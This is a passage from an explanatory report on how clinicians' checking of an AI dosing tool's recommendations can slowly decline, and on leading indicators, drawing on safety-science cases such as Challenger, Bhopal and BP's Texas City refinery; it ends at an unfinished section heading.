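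If a lawyer files a brief citing court cases that a chatbot invented, this scheme would classify the AI as too imaginative and perhaps its developers as at fault. Hoffmann's categories would allow an AI failure, a failure of oversight, or both, and a judge might call it negligence. All of these can be true. But De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues set out to study design, so their method has no category for an error that somebody used to catch. An analyst using their coding to look for declines in checking would find none, however common they were.

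The database also leaves out much of the slow change that matters here. Hoffmann acknowledges that many harms from AI never "materialize in discrete instances", gives overreliance in education as an example, and excludes them from the analysis. Because the database depends on journalists, it also overrepresents dramatic events. Hoffmann recommends mandatory incident reporting with more detail about the AI system involved. To spot a decline in checking, it would help even more if reports also recorded whether anyone had checked the output and how often people in that job normally do. Each reported harm would then at least prompt someone to measure the checking rate.

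### Whether a slow change in behaviour is a safety matter

Some people would say that growing trust in software doesn't belong in a safety report. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) could be used to support this objection, though it doesn't make it. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for how ideas about harm expand over time. Safety science has usually defined safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli show that writers on AI now also use "safety" to cover social injustice, human extinction, and milder effects on mood and mental wellbeing, including overdependence on chatbots.

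A hospital's safety manager might reasonably worry about monitoring staff attitudes. A nurse's opinion of a dosing tool doesn't injure anyone, and a safety department that tracks such opinions will have less time for falls and infections. The word "unsafe" may also come to mean little more than "undesirable".

The case for monitoring doesn't depend on treating trust as a harm, though this would be a good objection if it did. The harm in the invented unit is an ordinary overdose, which has always counted as a harm. The traditional definition of risk combines how severe a harm is with how likely it is. When the unit's staff check less, an overdose becomes almost four times as likely, though no more severe. Safety researchers have long studied overload, fatigue and distraction because they also make harm more likely. Too much information in a cockpit is a safety problem because it can make a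 pilot slow to react, whether or not the pilot minds.

The objection does limit what a safety department should measure. The department has good reason to care how often staff check the AI's output and how many errors they catch, but their feelings about the AI matter only as far as they help predict these things. The department also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which Fearnley and Habli describe as a value judgement. A hospital with a very accurate AI could sensibly accept less checking to save staff time, but it would need to know how often staff check, and incident reports don't provide that information.

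## How organisations come to treat the changed practice as normal

Even if the invented unit recorded how often its staff check the AI's recommendations, a manager who saw the figure every quarter could watch it fall from 90% to 30% without doing anything. NASA's engineers and managers knew for years about the faults that eventually destroyed two space shuttles, but judged the shuttles safe to fly with them. Several researchers have tried to explain such judgements, but they disagree about what goes wrong.

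### Turner and Rasmussen

In the 1970s the British sociologist Barry Turner studied the public inquiries into three disasters: the collapse of a colliery waste tip onto the Welsh village of Aberfan, a collision between a train and a road transporter at Hixon, and a fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, sets out the model he drew from them. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and takes precautions based on those beliefs. An "incubation period" follows, often lasting several years, in which events that contradict the beliefs accumulate and nobody notices or understands them. Finally, something happens that exposes how weak the defences have become.

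Turner gave several reasons why people miss these events. They may hold rigid beliefs, dismiss complaints from outsiders, or be reluctant to fear the worst. They may also concentrate on a "decoy", a problem that distracts them from a bigger one. For example, a hospital that focuses on whether its dosing tool leaks patient data may think it has dealt with the risks of AI.

Jens Rasmussen, who co-wrote *Going solid*, put more emphasis on pressure. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as moving around inside a space with three boundaries, which mark where the company goes bankrupt, where staff have more work than they will accept, and where the work is no longer safe. Managers try to avoid bankruptcy and staff look for easier ways to do things, and both tend to move the work towards the safety boundary. People constantly try small variations in how they work,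 and the cheaper and easier ones remain in use.

People in an organisation often can't tell how close the safety boundary is, because a well-designed system has several layers of defence. Someone who skips one layer sees no effect while the others hold. One of Rasmussen's cases is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Staff responsible for the ship's design, loading, timetable and crew had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see the combined effect of their decisions.

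Suppose the invented unit is extended so that a pharmacy checks the AI's recommendations before the ward does. The two teams check equally well, and their misses are independent. At first each team misses 19% of errors, so 3.6% get past both (19% × 19%). If checking falls to 30% in both places, each team misses 73%, and 53% get past both. Each team's miss rate has risen less than fourfold, but patients are exposed to almost 15 times as many errors. If only one team's checking had fallen, 14% of errors would get past both.

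### Vaughan and the Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The designers didn't expect the gas to touch the rings. In 1977 a test showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed. In January 1978, NASA engineers wrote in a memo that a proper seal was "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure".

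The shuttle flew anyway, and on its second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of the rings. *An Accident Rooted in History*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, describes how NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, responded to such findings by increasing the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In December 1982 NASA's Marshall centre formally accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup, and the flights continued. On 28 January 1986 a joint failed and Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

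The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In *System Effects*, she explains why the erosion didn't look like a warning at the time. Signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Others became routine, and damage that kept recurring the same way seemed to show that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. The shuttle also had anomalies in many parts on every mission, so one more didn't stand out.

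The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette in his *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Officials had argued that the rings had a "safety factor of three" because gas had burned only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Feynman replied that the rings weren't supposed to burn at all, so the damage was a sign that nobody understood the joint. Vaughan disagreed. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she writes that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because engineering analysis and later successes had convinced people that it was safe to fly.

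Feynman is right about the logic. He reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Challenger's last launch followed 24 successful shuttle launches. If the engineers were right, such a run still had a 79% chance of happening, so it was hardly any evidence for the managers' figure. But Vaughan's account of what people believed matters more for prevention. If managers had knowingly gambled, NASA could have solved the problem by replacing them. NASA did move or retire the managers responsible, but in 2003 it still lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a strike by foam insulation, which had been hitting shuttles for years.

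Accounts also differ on who knew about the O-ring problems. In *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the Commission found that the people who decided to launch were unaware of their recent history. According to Vaughan, everyone at NASA knew about the problems, but senior officials relied on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious they were. She calls this "structural secrecy". Each level passes its conclusion upwards and the next level builds on it, so nobody has to hide anything. In the invented hospital, a board might read every quarter that "a clinician approves all AI recommendations". This would be true, but the board could not learn from it how much checking clinicians do.

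### Snook and Dekker

Scott Snook studied a 1994 accident in which two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* summarises Snook's theory of "practical drift". Different groups develop ways of working that are efficient for them, and repeated success reinforces these habits until they conflict with the wider rules. In Iraq, the helicopter crews and fighter pilots were using different radio frequencies in the same airspace. Such a mismatch can last for years because it does harm only when the groups suddenly depend on each other.

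Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) extends this to whole organisations. One of his main cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a badly worn screw in its tail failed. The airline had lengthened the time between the screw's lubrications in several steps over the years. Dekker attributes drift to organisations adapting to many competing demands, and he criticises Turner for focusing too much on broken components. That seems unfair to Turner, who wrote that the last error before a disaster is "relatively unimportant".

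These theories would lead the hospital to do different things. If Turner is right, parts of the warning are scattered across the pharmacy's log, the ward's rota and a complaint from an agency nurse, and someone needs to put them together. Rasmussen would expect that to help only briefly unless the hospital also eased the pressure or showed staff where the safe limit was. Snook's theory suggests comparing what each ward does with what other wards assume it does. Vaughan's is the most worrying for a hospital that hopes to solve the problem with better data, because NASA had the data. Dekker's gives the least practical guidance, because if ordinary adaptation causes drift, it is hard to tell which observation should count as a warning.

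### The moving baseline

A standard can slip a long way if people keep comparing the present with the recent past. Feynman described an example from the space shuttle's main engines. The original rule certified an engine for a given running time only if two samples had run for twice as long without failing, and the US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. The earliest cracks appeared after 1,375 seconds, adjusted for power. NASA then allowed blades to run for up to that long, which removed the safety factor of two. Later it counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he doubted that anyone knew this well enough.

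The invented unit's checking rate can slip in the same way. Suppose its manager investigates any fall of ten percentage points or more.

| Quarter | Average checking rate | Change from previous quarter | Change from first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | – | – |
| 2 | 80% | −8 points | −8 points |
| 3 | 72% | −8 points | −16 points |
| 5 | 56% | −8 points | −31 points |
| 8 | 33% | −8 points | −55 points |

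If she compares each quarter with the one before, she never investigates. If she compares each quarter with the first, she investigates in the third, when staff still check most recommendations. A steady fall that is smaller each quarter than the alarm threshold never triggers a quarter-on-quarter alarm, however long it lasts.

Percentages can be even more misleading. The number of errors getting through each month rises by seven every quarter, but if the manager somehow knew that number, she would see it rise by 33% in the second quarter and by only 11% in the eighth. She might conclude that the problem was levelling off.

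A fixed baseline can still be a poor one. Staff might have checked unusually carefully in the first quarter because the tool was new, or their checking might already have been poor, as with the Volvo drivers who were distracted about a third of the time from the start. A better baseline is the checking rate the hospital assumed when it decided the tool was safe to use. The hospital can change that figure later, but it should have to give a reason.

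In 1984, a release of methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, from Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, describes the plant as losing money and cutting costs. Its operating manual required a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical cool. The plant had turned the unit off, most likely to save money, and raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound to match. At the old setting the alarm would presumably have sounded constantly, so the change may have looked like getting rid of a nuisance, but it also removed the early warning of a rise in temperature.

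Union Carbide had other warnings. An audit two years earlier had listed broken safety devices, leaking valves and most of the practices that led directly to the disaster, and a similar accident the year before had killed one person. The company didn't make sure anyone fixed the problems. A hospital could innocently repeat the mistake with the alarm. If its dashboard shows a warning whenever checking drops below 80%, and a new staffing plan keeps that warning on permanently, somebody will probably suggest lowering the limit to 60%.

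### What has been documented with AI

The software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues followed until April 2026 fits part of this pattern, because human review declined as AI doubled its developers' output. Some of the approvals reviewers gave without comment may have become a formality, or the reviewers may have read good code carefully and had nothing to add. The company also chose to automate much of the review, so the change was not only drift. We would call it normalisation of deviance in Vaughan's sense if the company had noticed errors that reviewers missed and then decided to tolerate more of them, but the study reports no evidence of this.

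At the company Ye and Ranganathan studied, extra work came to be expected, so the baseline for workload moved. Neither study shows managers cutting review time because the AI had performed well. Siddique predicts this for engineers who analyse hazards, but on theoretical grounds.

If it does happen, staffing could make the change hard to reverse. Once the invented unit checks only 30% of recommendations, it spends 200 fewer hours a month on checking than at the start. A finance department that sets next year's budget from this year's hours will cut those hours. To go back to the old checking rate, the unit would then have to ask for more than one extra full-time employee, without any record of the harm this would prevent.

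Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, connect AI to the older disasters more directly, but mostly by analogy. They pair Challenger with the habit of treating an AI model's benchmark scores as proof of safety, and Chernobyl with the rush to release new models. The comparisons are plausible, but the paper doesn't document an AI developer's standards slipping year by year as NASA's did. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) is a set of predictions, in which three experts foresee AI both harming and improving the way aviation staff treat safety.

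Kroll and colleagues discuss some real AI failures, including the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's software failed to recognise her, and prosecutors charged the safety driver. Kroll and colleagues use the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. The term aptly describes what can happen when human approval becomes a formality. A nurse who clicks "approve" 300 times a shift keeps the hospital's record of human oversight complete, and if a patient dies, the record shows that she approved the dose.

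They also describe an existing practice that makes it harder to move the baseline. Large internet companies often give a service an "error budget", such as 43 minutes of downtime a month. Once a team has used it up, it has to delay new features. Managers can usually overrule this, but the companies deliberately make doing so difficult and require a written review afterwards. The budget works because managers agree to the limit before they know which launch it will delay. They still have to keep to it, though, and downtime is much easier to measure than a nurse's attention.

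### The problem of hindsight

After an accident, investigators can nearly always find drift. Rasmussen points out that people almost never follow rules to the letter, which is why workers can disrupt an organisation by "working to rule". An investigator who looks for a broken rule will therefore find one, whether or not it contributed to the accident. Leveson believes that major accidents always have warning signs, but accepts that people may be able to recognise them only in hindsight.

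The American sociologist Charles Perrow, quoted in *Barry Turner*, made the related objection that accident investigations examine systems that failed but not similar ones that didn't. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 chemical plants have a disaster in a decade, and investigators find drift at all ten. Their reports would be the same whether 100 or 900 of the 1,000 plants had drifted. If 100 had drifted, one in ten of those had a disaster and none of the others did, so drift is a very serious warning. If 900 had drifted, about 1.1% of those had a disaster, against 1% of all plants, so we learn almost nothing about a plant's risk from knowing that it has drifted.

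We have some reason to think that drift without disaster is common. The Norwegian freight yard whose staff never set the parking brake on standing trains ran for nearly 40 years without a serious accident. Vaughan notes that the Columbia accident drew attention to everything that had gone wrong since Challenger, and that people tended to overlook the mistakes NASA's reforms had prevented.

Columbia is also weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than it seems. The investigating board found the same pattern as in Challenger, but Vaughan worked on its staff, and its report used her concepts. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces Rasmussen's drift in a computer simulation, which shows that his mechanism can work as he described, but not how often it does.

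Hindsight doesn't explain everything, however. NASA's engineers objected to the joint in writing eight years before Challenger, and the auditors at Bhopal listed the faults two years before the gas escaped. NASA grounded the shuttle for other problems, such as a cracked fuel duct, when the danger was obvious. This suggests that NASA normalised ambiguous faults in particular, which is more specific than "organisations drift" and easier to test. A fair test would also count the written warnings that were not followed by an accident.

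### Telling harmful drift from useful adaptation

Some departures from the rules make work safer. People usually write procedures for one task at a time, but those who follow them have several tasks and a deadline. Rasmussen cites studies of nuclear power operators whose departures from formal rules looked quite rational given their workload. He also argues that working close to a known boundary may be safer than insisting on a large margin, which people under pressure will erode in unpredictable ways. A ward that stops double-checking harmless vitamin doses and spends the time on opioids has departed from its procedure but probably made its patients safer.

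The hospital can't tell from the fall in checking alone whether it has a problem. It also needs to measure how often the AI is wrong without relying on staff who may have stopped checking. A pharmacist could re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen recommendations in about 83 hours, at five minutes each. Assuming she recognised every error, she would find about ten if the AI was still wrong 1% of the time, and about two if its error rate had fallen to 0.2%. If the hospital took six or more errors as a sign that the AI hadn't improved, it would detect the first case 93% of the time and raise a false alarm in the second less than 2% of the time.

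A low error rate would justify less checking on ordinary days. To justify it at other times, the hospital would need evidence that staff could check more again if the AI got worse, even in a bad winter, and that the pharmacy hadn't cut its own checks because it was relying on the ward's. A ward that recorded why it expected the change to be safe before making it, and then measured the result, has much stronger evidence than one that noticed two years later that nothing terrible had happened.

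To test the theories, researchers would have to record practice at many hospitals before anything goes wrong, including hospitals where nothing ever does. Comparing 100 units like the invented one, where checking declined, with 100 where checking held steady would probably show a difference in harms within two years, provided that the hospitals found and counted harms equally well in both groups.

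## Leading indicators built on the assumptions that keep a system safe

The hospital in the invented example needs a warning that comes before the AI's errors hurt a patient and doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. Oil and chemical companies began looking hard for such warnings after accidents at two BP sites whose injury records had looked good.

### Grangemouth and Texas City

Within two weeks in May and June 2000, BP's petrochemical complex at Grangemouth in Scotland had a major power failure, a burst steam main and a serious fire. The only reported injury was to a dog walker 300 metres away, who tripped over the dog and hurt their ribs. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, led the investigation, and its *Major Incident Investigation Report* (2003) attributed the lack of casualties to "only good fortune".

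The site had a good safety record, judged by injuries that kept people off work. Travers (2025) recalls in *Key Performance Indicators* that BP still didn't know how well it was managing its major hazards, and that its management system discouraged people from reporting bad news. As on the Macondo rig, a good injury record mainly meant that few people had slipped or fallen. Preventing explosions, which the industry calls process safety, depends instead on things like whether the alarms work and the pipes are sound.

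The investigators recommended that companies develop indicators specifically for major hazards. Most had not done so by March 2005, when an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The site's recorded injury rate had been a third of the industry average. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) reports that the rate improved so much in 2004 that BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce. Three people died at the site that year, but the injury rate excluded deaths.

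BP set up an independent panel, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker, to examine its American refineries. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling process hazards (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

BP did have a better figure, the number of spills and other leaks at Texas City, which rose from 399 to 607 a year between 2002 and 2004. With counts this large, luck might plausibly explain a difference of about 60, but not 208. Perhaps staff had become better at reporting leaks, but that would have been worth finding out too. Hopkins says the number of leaks didn't matter to BP. For most workers, half the bonus depended on cutting costs and a tenth on safety, which BP measured by injuries.

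### The dispute over "leading" and "lagging"

BP's mistake was to count the wrong kind of accident. The Baker panel said roughly that BP relied on lagging indicators and needed leading ones, but Hopkins points out that the panel's most prominent recommendation was to count fires, explosions, leaks and process-related injuries, which are all things that have already gone wrong.

HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006) has a similar problem. Its formal definition makes an alarm that fails a routine test a leading indicator, but one of its examples lists the same failure as lagging. Hopkins suggests looking instead at three kinds of measure, which also apply to the hospital:

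| What it measures | At a refinery | In the hospital unit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety activity | Share of alarm tests done on time | Share of recommendations that staff check |
| Failures found by testing | Share of alarms that fail the test | Share of known errors that staff miss in a test |
| Failures in use | Alarms that fail when needed | Wrong recommendations that get past staff |

Hopkins prefers to measure safety by failures in use whenever they are frequent enough to give a meaningful rate. He gives the example of China's coal mines, where by his figures well over 10,000 miners died each year. If the mines doubled their safety audits and just as many miners died, nobody should conclude that safety had improved. A single site may go years without a death, so its managers have to count events that come earlier in the sequence leading to one. Hopkins advises them to go back only as far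 as necessary to find events frequent enough to count.

His paper drew more than 20 contributions to a debate in the journal *Safety Science*. Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, reports that some contributors defended the distinction between leading and lagging indicators but disagreed about what it meant, while others, including David Woods, thought other questions mattered more. Mazri traces the confusion to economics, where a leading indicator moves before a turning point such as a recession. In safety, there is no agreement on what counts as the turning point, which could be a leak, the failure of one safeguard, or a change in how a company works.

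Hopkins seems right that the label is secondary, but in the hospital the events have to be visible to someone whose attention hasn't faded, as well as frequent. Between 19 and 73 wrong recommendations get past the unit's staff every month, enough for a useful rate, but staff don't know about most of them. The unit therefore has to measure staff's checking directly or test whether they catch errors.

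### Leveson's method

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who served on the Baker panel, thinks that decades of looking for indicators that suit a whole industry have produced little. Leveson proposes starting from the safety-critical assumptions of one particular system, meaning beliefs about people, technology or surroundings that must stay true for it to stay safe. She adapted the idea from a planning method that the RAND Corporation developed mainly for the US Army. It works as follows:

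1. **Find the assumptions.** Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then ask how each person or device could bring those conditions about: by failing to do something necessary, by doing something harmful, by acting at the wrong time, or by stopping too soon or carrying on too long. Each safeguard against these failures rests on assumptions, which they write down.
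2. **Judge whether each assumption could fail.** They ask only whether it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating a probability.
3. **Protect the assumptions.** Shaping actions help keep an assumption true, for example by making a safety step hard to skip. Hedging actions prepare for it to fail. Signposts are foreseeable changes, such as new equipment, that trigger a fresh analysis. Checks test whether the assumption still holds, and can catch changes that nobody planned.
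4. **Decide the response in advance.** For each indicator, they record the assumption behind it, how and when to check it, and what to do if it has failed. Someone has to be responsible for checking and acting, preferably someone who isn't also under pressure to meet a deadline.

Leveson's main example is TCAS, a device that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers assumed that for about 20 years there would be no more than 24 aircraft within five nautical miles. As traffic approaches that density, engineers need to redo the calculations that depend on this assumption.

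Other assumptions concerned people. One was that pilots would follow TCAS if its instructions conflicted with an air traffic controller's. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after receiving conflicting instructions. Leveson reports that the airline involved had for a long time not trained its pilots to follow TCAS, and that the control centre had for a while left one controller on duty at night instead of two. Regular checks could have revealed both problems before the collision. However, these two assumptions are easier to pick out after an accident, and TCAS had many others.

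At Überlingen, safety depended on people obeying a machine, whereas in the hypothetical hospital it depends on people being ready to disagree with one. More frequent overrides could therefore be a good or bad sign, depending on which behavior the system's design assumes.

The second step is the most unusual, because engineers normally rank hazards by probability. Leveson argues against this practice, citing the batteries on Boeing's 787, which Boeing expected to fail once in 10 million flight hours. Two failed in the first 52,000 hours, almost 400 times the expected rate. She also cites psychological research suggesting that people underestimate the chance of slow, cumulative changes because they find dramatic events easier to imagine. A hospital can agree that its nurses could stop checking much more easily than it can estimate how likely that is. If it relied on an estimate, it might well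 put the probability too low and forget about the risk.

The drawback is a long list of assumptions, because nearly everything about human behaviour could change. Leveson would rank them by how bad the consequences would be. She also lets engineers ignore very implausible events, such as a meteorite hitting an aircraft, and accepts that one could call this likelihood under another name. That seems a reasonable compromise, since a rough judgement that something is absurd is less likely to be badly wrong than a calculated probability of one in 10 million.

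There is some evidence that the method is practical. An early version, applied to a new safety authority at NASA, identified 250 potential risks, most of which didn't need continuous monitoring. Researchers using a related method at a drinking water plant found 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant, and its managers adopted 14. These results show that the method can identify risks and warning signs that experienced people consider worth watching, but they don't show that it prevents accidents. Leveson calls her experience with TCAS anecdotal and asks for more careful evaluation.

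### Applying the method to the hospital unit

In the invented unit, the loss is a patient harmed by a wrong recommendation, and the hazard is a wrong recommendation that nobody stops. Suppose the hospital accepted, when it approved the AI, that up to 28 of every 100 errors would go uncaught. To stay within that limit, staff have to check at least 80% of recommendations and recognise 90% of the errors they check, which gives a catch rate of 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

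| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff examine recommendations independently | Share of recommendations for which staff consult the patient's own data before accepting, each month | Below 80% | The head nurse finds out why within two weeks. Until then, a second person checks all high-risk drugs |
| Staff can still do the task alone | Share of test cases that staff get right with the AI off, each quarter | More than 5 points below the level before the AI arrived | The training lead schedules regular work without the AI, and the unit takes on no extra patients |
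| Volume leaves time to check | Hours left for checking after all other work, each month | Below 280 hours | The manager adds staff or turns down work |

The thresholds, like the unit, are invented, but the hospital could justify the first one by the errors it had agreed to accept. In the original two-year decline, checking drops below 80% in month 5, when there is still a 94% chance that no patient has been harmed since the start. Even after checking had fallen to 30%, it would take more than 15 years of counting harms to detect the rise reliably. This comparison somewhat overstates the indicator's advantage because it assumes that the hospital can measure checking exactly, whereas software can record that a nurse opened a patient's chart but not whether she thought about it.

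To check the second assumption, the hospital has to test staff before it starts using the AI. The Polish colonoscopy centres could look for a decline only because they had records of the same kind of work from before they introduced the AI.

The third indicator can give a warning before anyone's behaviour changes. Checking 80% of 10,000 recommendations takes 267 hours, so a threshold of 280 hours leaves a small margin. If the unit's other work grows as in the earlier workload example, the hours left for checking fall below 280 in month 4, one month before checking falls below 80%. A signpost could help even sooner, by showing the manager a problem on the day someone proposes a plan. If the hospital planned to close another ward and send the unit 2,000 more recommendations a month, checking 80% of the new total would take 320 of the unit's 400 hours, leaving 80 for other work that already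 takes 100.

Writing down the third assumption also shows that it was false for bad winters before any gradual change began. A bad winter adds 150 hours of other work, which leaves only 150 hours for checking even in month 1. As a hedging action, the hospital could arrange 117 hours of extra cover for such months in advance.

Shaping actions need checking too. In the experiment with heart sound recordings, people who had to commit to an answer first did no better at resisting the AI's mistakes. The software could hide its recommendation until the nurse has entered her own dose, to keep her thinking, but this may not help her resist its mistakes.

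Meeting each threshold separately also doesn't guarantee safety. If staff check 82% of recommendations but have come to recognise only 80% of the errors they check, the first indicator looks fine while about 34 of every 100 errors get through. The hospital would also need to measure the catch rate directly, for example by planting errors.

### Asking about what nobody wrote down

A list of assumptions covers only what somebody thought of. Erik Hollnagel's *Safety-II in Practice* (2018) takes a broader approach, assessing how well an organisation can respond to events, monitor what is happening, learn from experience and anticipate the future. Staff answer questions about each of these four "potentials" on a scale, then repeat the exercise later to see what has changed.

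For the invented unit, the questions might cover whether staff have practised working through an AI outage, whether anyone knows how much checking happens now, whether the unit studies ordinary shifts as well as accidents, and who is thinking about next winter. It is useful for a manager to discover that they can't answer one of these questions. The scores are less reliable, because they depend on people's judgement of their own habits. Users in the study of multi-agent systems still rated themselves as careful verifiers after they had begun accepting outputs that merely looked plausible.

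Codourey and Gonzalez (2026), in *The Weak Signal Cultivation Model*, offer a way to record worries that don't amount to an incident. A team of four to eight people meets every two weeks, with a whiteboard or a printed form, to discuss a few concerns. Each person scores a concern from 0 to 4 for how serious it is now and how strongly it is growing. The team averages the scores and multiplies them by 2.5 to get two coordinates, x and y, between 0 and 10. It then moves the concern from its old position towards the new one, so that a single meeting doesn't have too much influence. The concern goes to the formal safety system when:

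√(x² + y²) ≥ 7.07

A nurse could use this to raise the feeling that "we don't really look at these any more", which doesn't fit on an incident form. But the threshold may be too high for slow changes. Suppose the team scores a decline in checking as 1 for seriousness, because nobody has been hurt, and 2 for growth. The coordinates can't exceed 2.5 and 5, so the distance never exceeds 5.6, however long the decline continues. The growth score would have to average almost 2.7 to trigger escalation if seriousness stayed at 1. People who compare each fortnight with the last are unlikely to score a slow decline that highly.

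Codourey and Gonzalez record each concern's whole path, so a careful reader might still spot the trend. They also warn that team members may defer to the most senior person, and that teams may give up when nothing seems to happen. Their one detailed example, a smell of gas at a loading dock, uses made-up data, and they have not yet tested whether the model helps prevent accidents.

### Safety-II and its critics

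Hollnagel's four potentials are part of a larger argument that contrasts two approaches to safety. Safety-I, his name for conventional safety management, tries to prevent things from going wrong. Safety-II studies why everyday work usually goes right, including how people adapt to conditions that nobody planned for.

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, calls this "a giant step backward". She says Safety-I is a straw man, because in 40 years she has not seen an industry that works the way Hollnagel describes, or met an engineer who believed designers could foresee everything. She also objects that Safety-II concentrates almost entirely on the people operating a system, when engineers need to build resilience into the whole system.

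Hollnagel's 2014 book ends by recommending that organisations keep their existing methods and also study successes, as Leveson acknowledges with some frustration. *The Emperor has no clothes* (2022), another critique, quotes an earlier statement by Hollnagel and a co-author that Safety-II is "a new perspective" on events, not a separate discipline or practice. If so, a hospital could adopt it without giving up anything that works. But the hospital would still need a way to decide what to measure and when to act, which Leveson's method provides.

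Hollnagel and Leveson also disagree about whether safety competes with productivity. Hollnagel says it does when safety work concentrates on preventing bad outcomes, while Leveson replies that preventing accidents usually makes organisations more productive. That may be true of refinery explosions, but it isn't obviously true of the hospital unit. In month 1, staff spend 300 hours checking and stop 81 errors, which prevents about 0.04 harms. That is roughly 7,400 hours per harm prevented, or more than four years of full-time work for one person. The hospital may well think this worthwhile, but a manager who needs to save time will notice how many hours checking takes.

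Safety-II is right to focus on ordinary days when nothing goes wrong, because that is when slow changes in how people use AI happen. It might also reveal useful habits that no designer knew about, such as a nurse always rechecking doses for small children. But someone has to compare ordinary work with a standard. When staff check 30% of the AI's recommendations, 99 in 100 recommendations are still right and nearly every patient is fine. An observer who asked why things were going so well could easily conclude that the unit had found an efficient way of working.

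### Proposals for aviation

ICAO requires airlines to run safety management systems, which are formal arrangements for finding hazards, controlling them and confirming that the controls work. Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry (2026), in *The Role of Safety Management Systems*, propose three leading indicators for risks that grow gradually through changes in trust, reliance or workload:

- trends in how often people override the AI
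- how often people and the AI reach conflicting decisions
- anomalies in how the AI signals its confidence

The proposal is conceptual. Ziakkas and colleagues mention that Turkish Airlines, the Lufthansa Group and Sky Express have planned or begun to use AI analytics in their safety systems, but they present no data on whether these indicators give early warning.

The override rate shows why an indicator needs an assumption behind it. Suppose staff in the hospital unit override only the errors they catch, which at first means 0.81% of recommendations. If checking falls from 90% to 30% of recommendations, the override rate drops to 0.27%. If checking stays at 90% and the AI improves until only 0.2% of its recommendations are wrong, the rate drops to 0.16%, so the safer change produces the larger fall. Anyone using this indicator would also need an independent estimate of how often the AI is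 wrong.

Conflicting decisions have the same problem, and people may no longer make their own decision before seeing the AI's. The confidence signal seems more promising because it tests the specific assumption that the AI warns people when it is unsure. An airline could compare the AI's stated confidence with how often the AI is right, without asking pilots to notice anything. This would reveal a change in the AI but not in the pilots.

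Ziakkas and colleagues also want airlines to encourage staff to report odd behaviour by AI, which staff may dismiss as a technical matter. That would probably help with visible anomalies, but it again relies on what people notice.

### Whether leading indicators predict accidents

There is little evidence that leading indicators predict major accidents. Leveson says that decades of large efforts on general indicators have brought little progress. Mazri adds that nobody has shown that the fixed proportions of Heinrich's triangle hold for major process accidents.

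Safety climate, meaning workers' perceptions of how their company treats safety, has been studied more. Earlier studies had linked it to safe behaviour and accidents. *Leading and lagging Process safety climate incident relationships at one year* (Payne, 2010) examined the relationship in both directions among a large sample of chemical workers. The direction matters because a bad accident can make people think worse of their employer's safety, so a survey taken afterwards could match the accident record without having predicted any accidents.

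A warning that prevents an accident looks the same in the data as a false alarm, because no accident follows either one. If the hospital's manager sees checking fall to 78%, adds staff and brings it back up, probably nobody gets hurt. An indicator that people act on will therefore seem to predict accidents less well than one they ignore.

Collecting more indicators doesn't solve the problem. Leveson reports that NASA's shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost Columbia, and that none of them helped to predict the loss or reveal that the programme was becoming more dangerous. If each metric had a 5% chance of giving a false alarm in any month, there would be about 30 false alarms a month. Anyone who raised a real concern would have had to explain why it mattered more than the others. After an accident, an investigator could also find several metrics that seemed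 to have predicted it.

A hospital can get better evidence by testing one link at a time. Mazri notes that HSE's approach makes this easier because it compares each safeguard's upkeep with how well that safeguard works, rather than with the number of accidents. In the invented unit, a complete review of one month's recommendations would find about 19 uncaught errors if staff check 90% of the recommendations and about 73 if they check 30%. This would show within a month that less checking lets more errors through. Showing that more uncaught errors harm more patients would still require data from many hospitals, though few people would doubt that link.

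### When an indicator becomes a target

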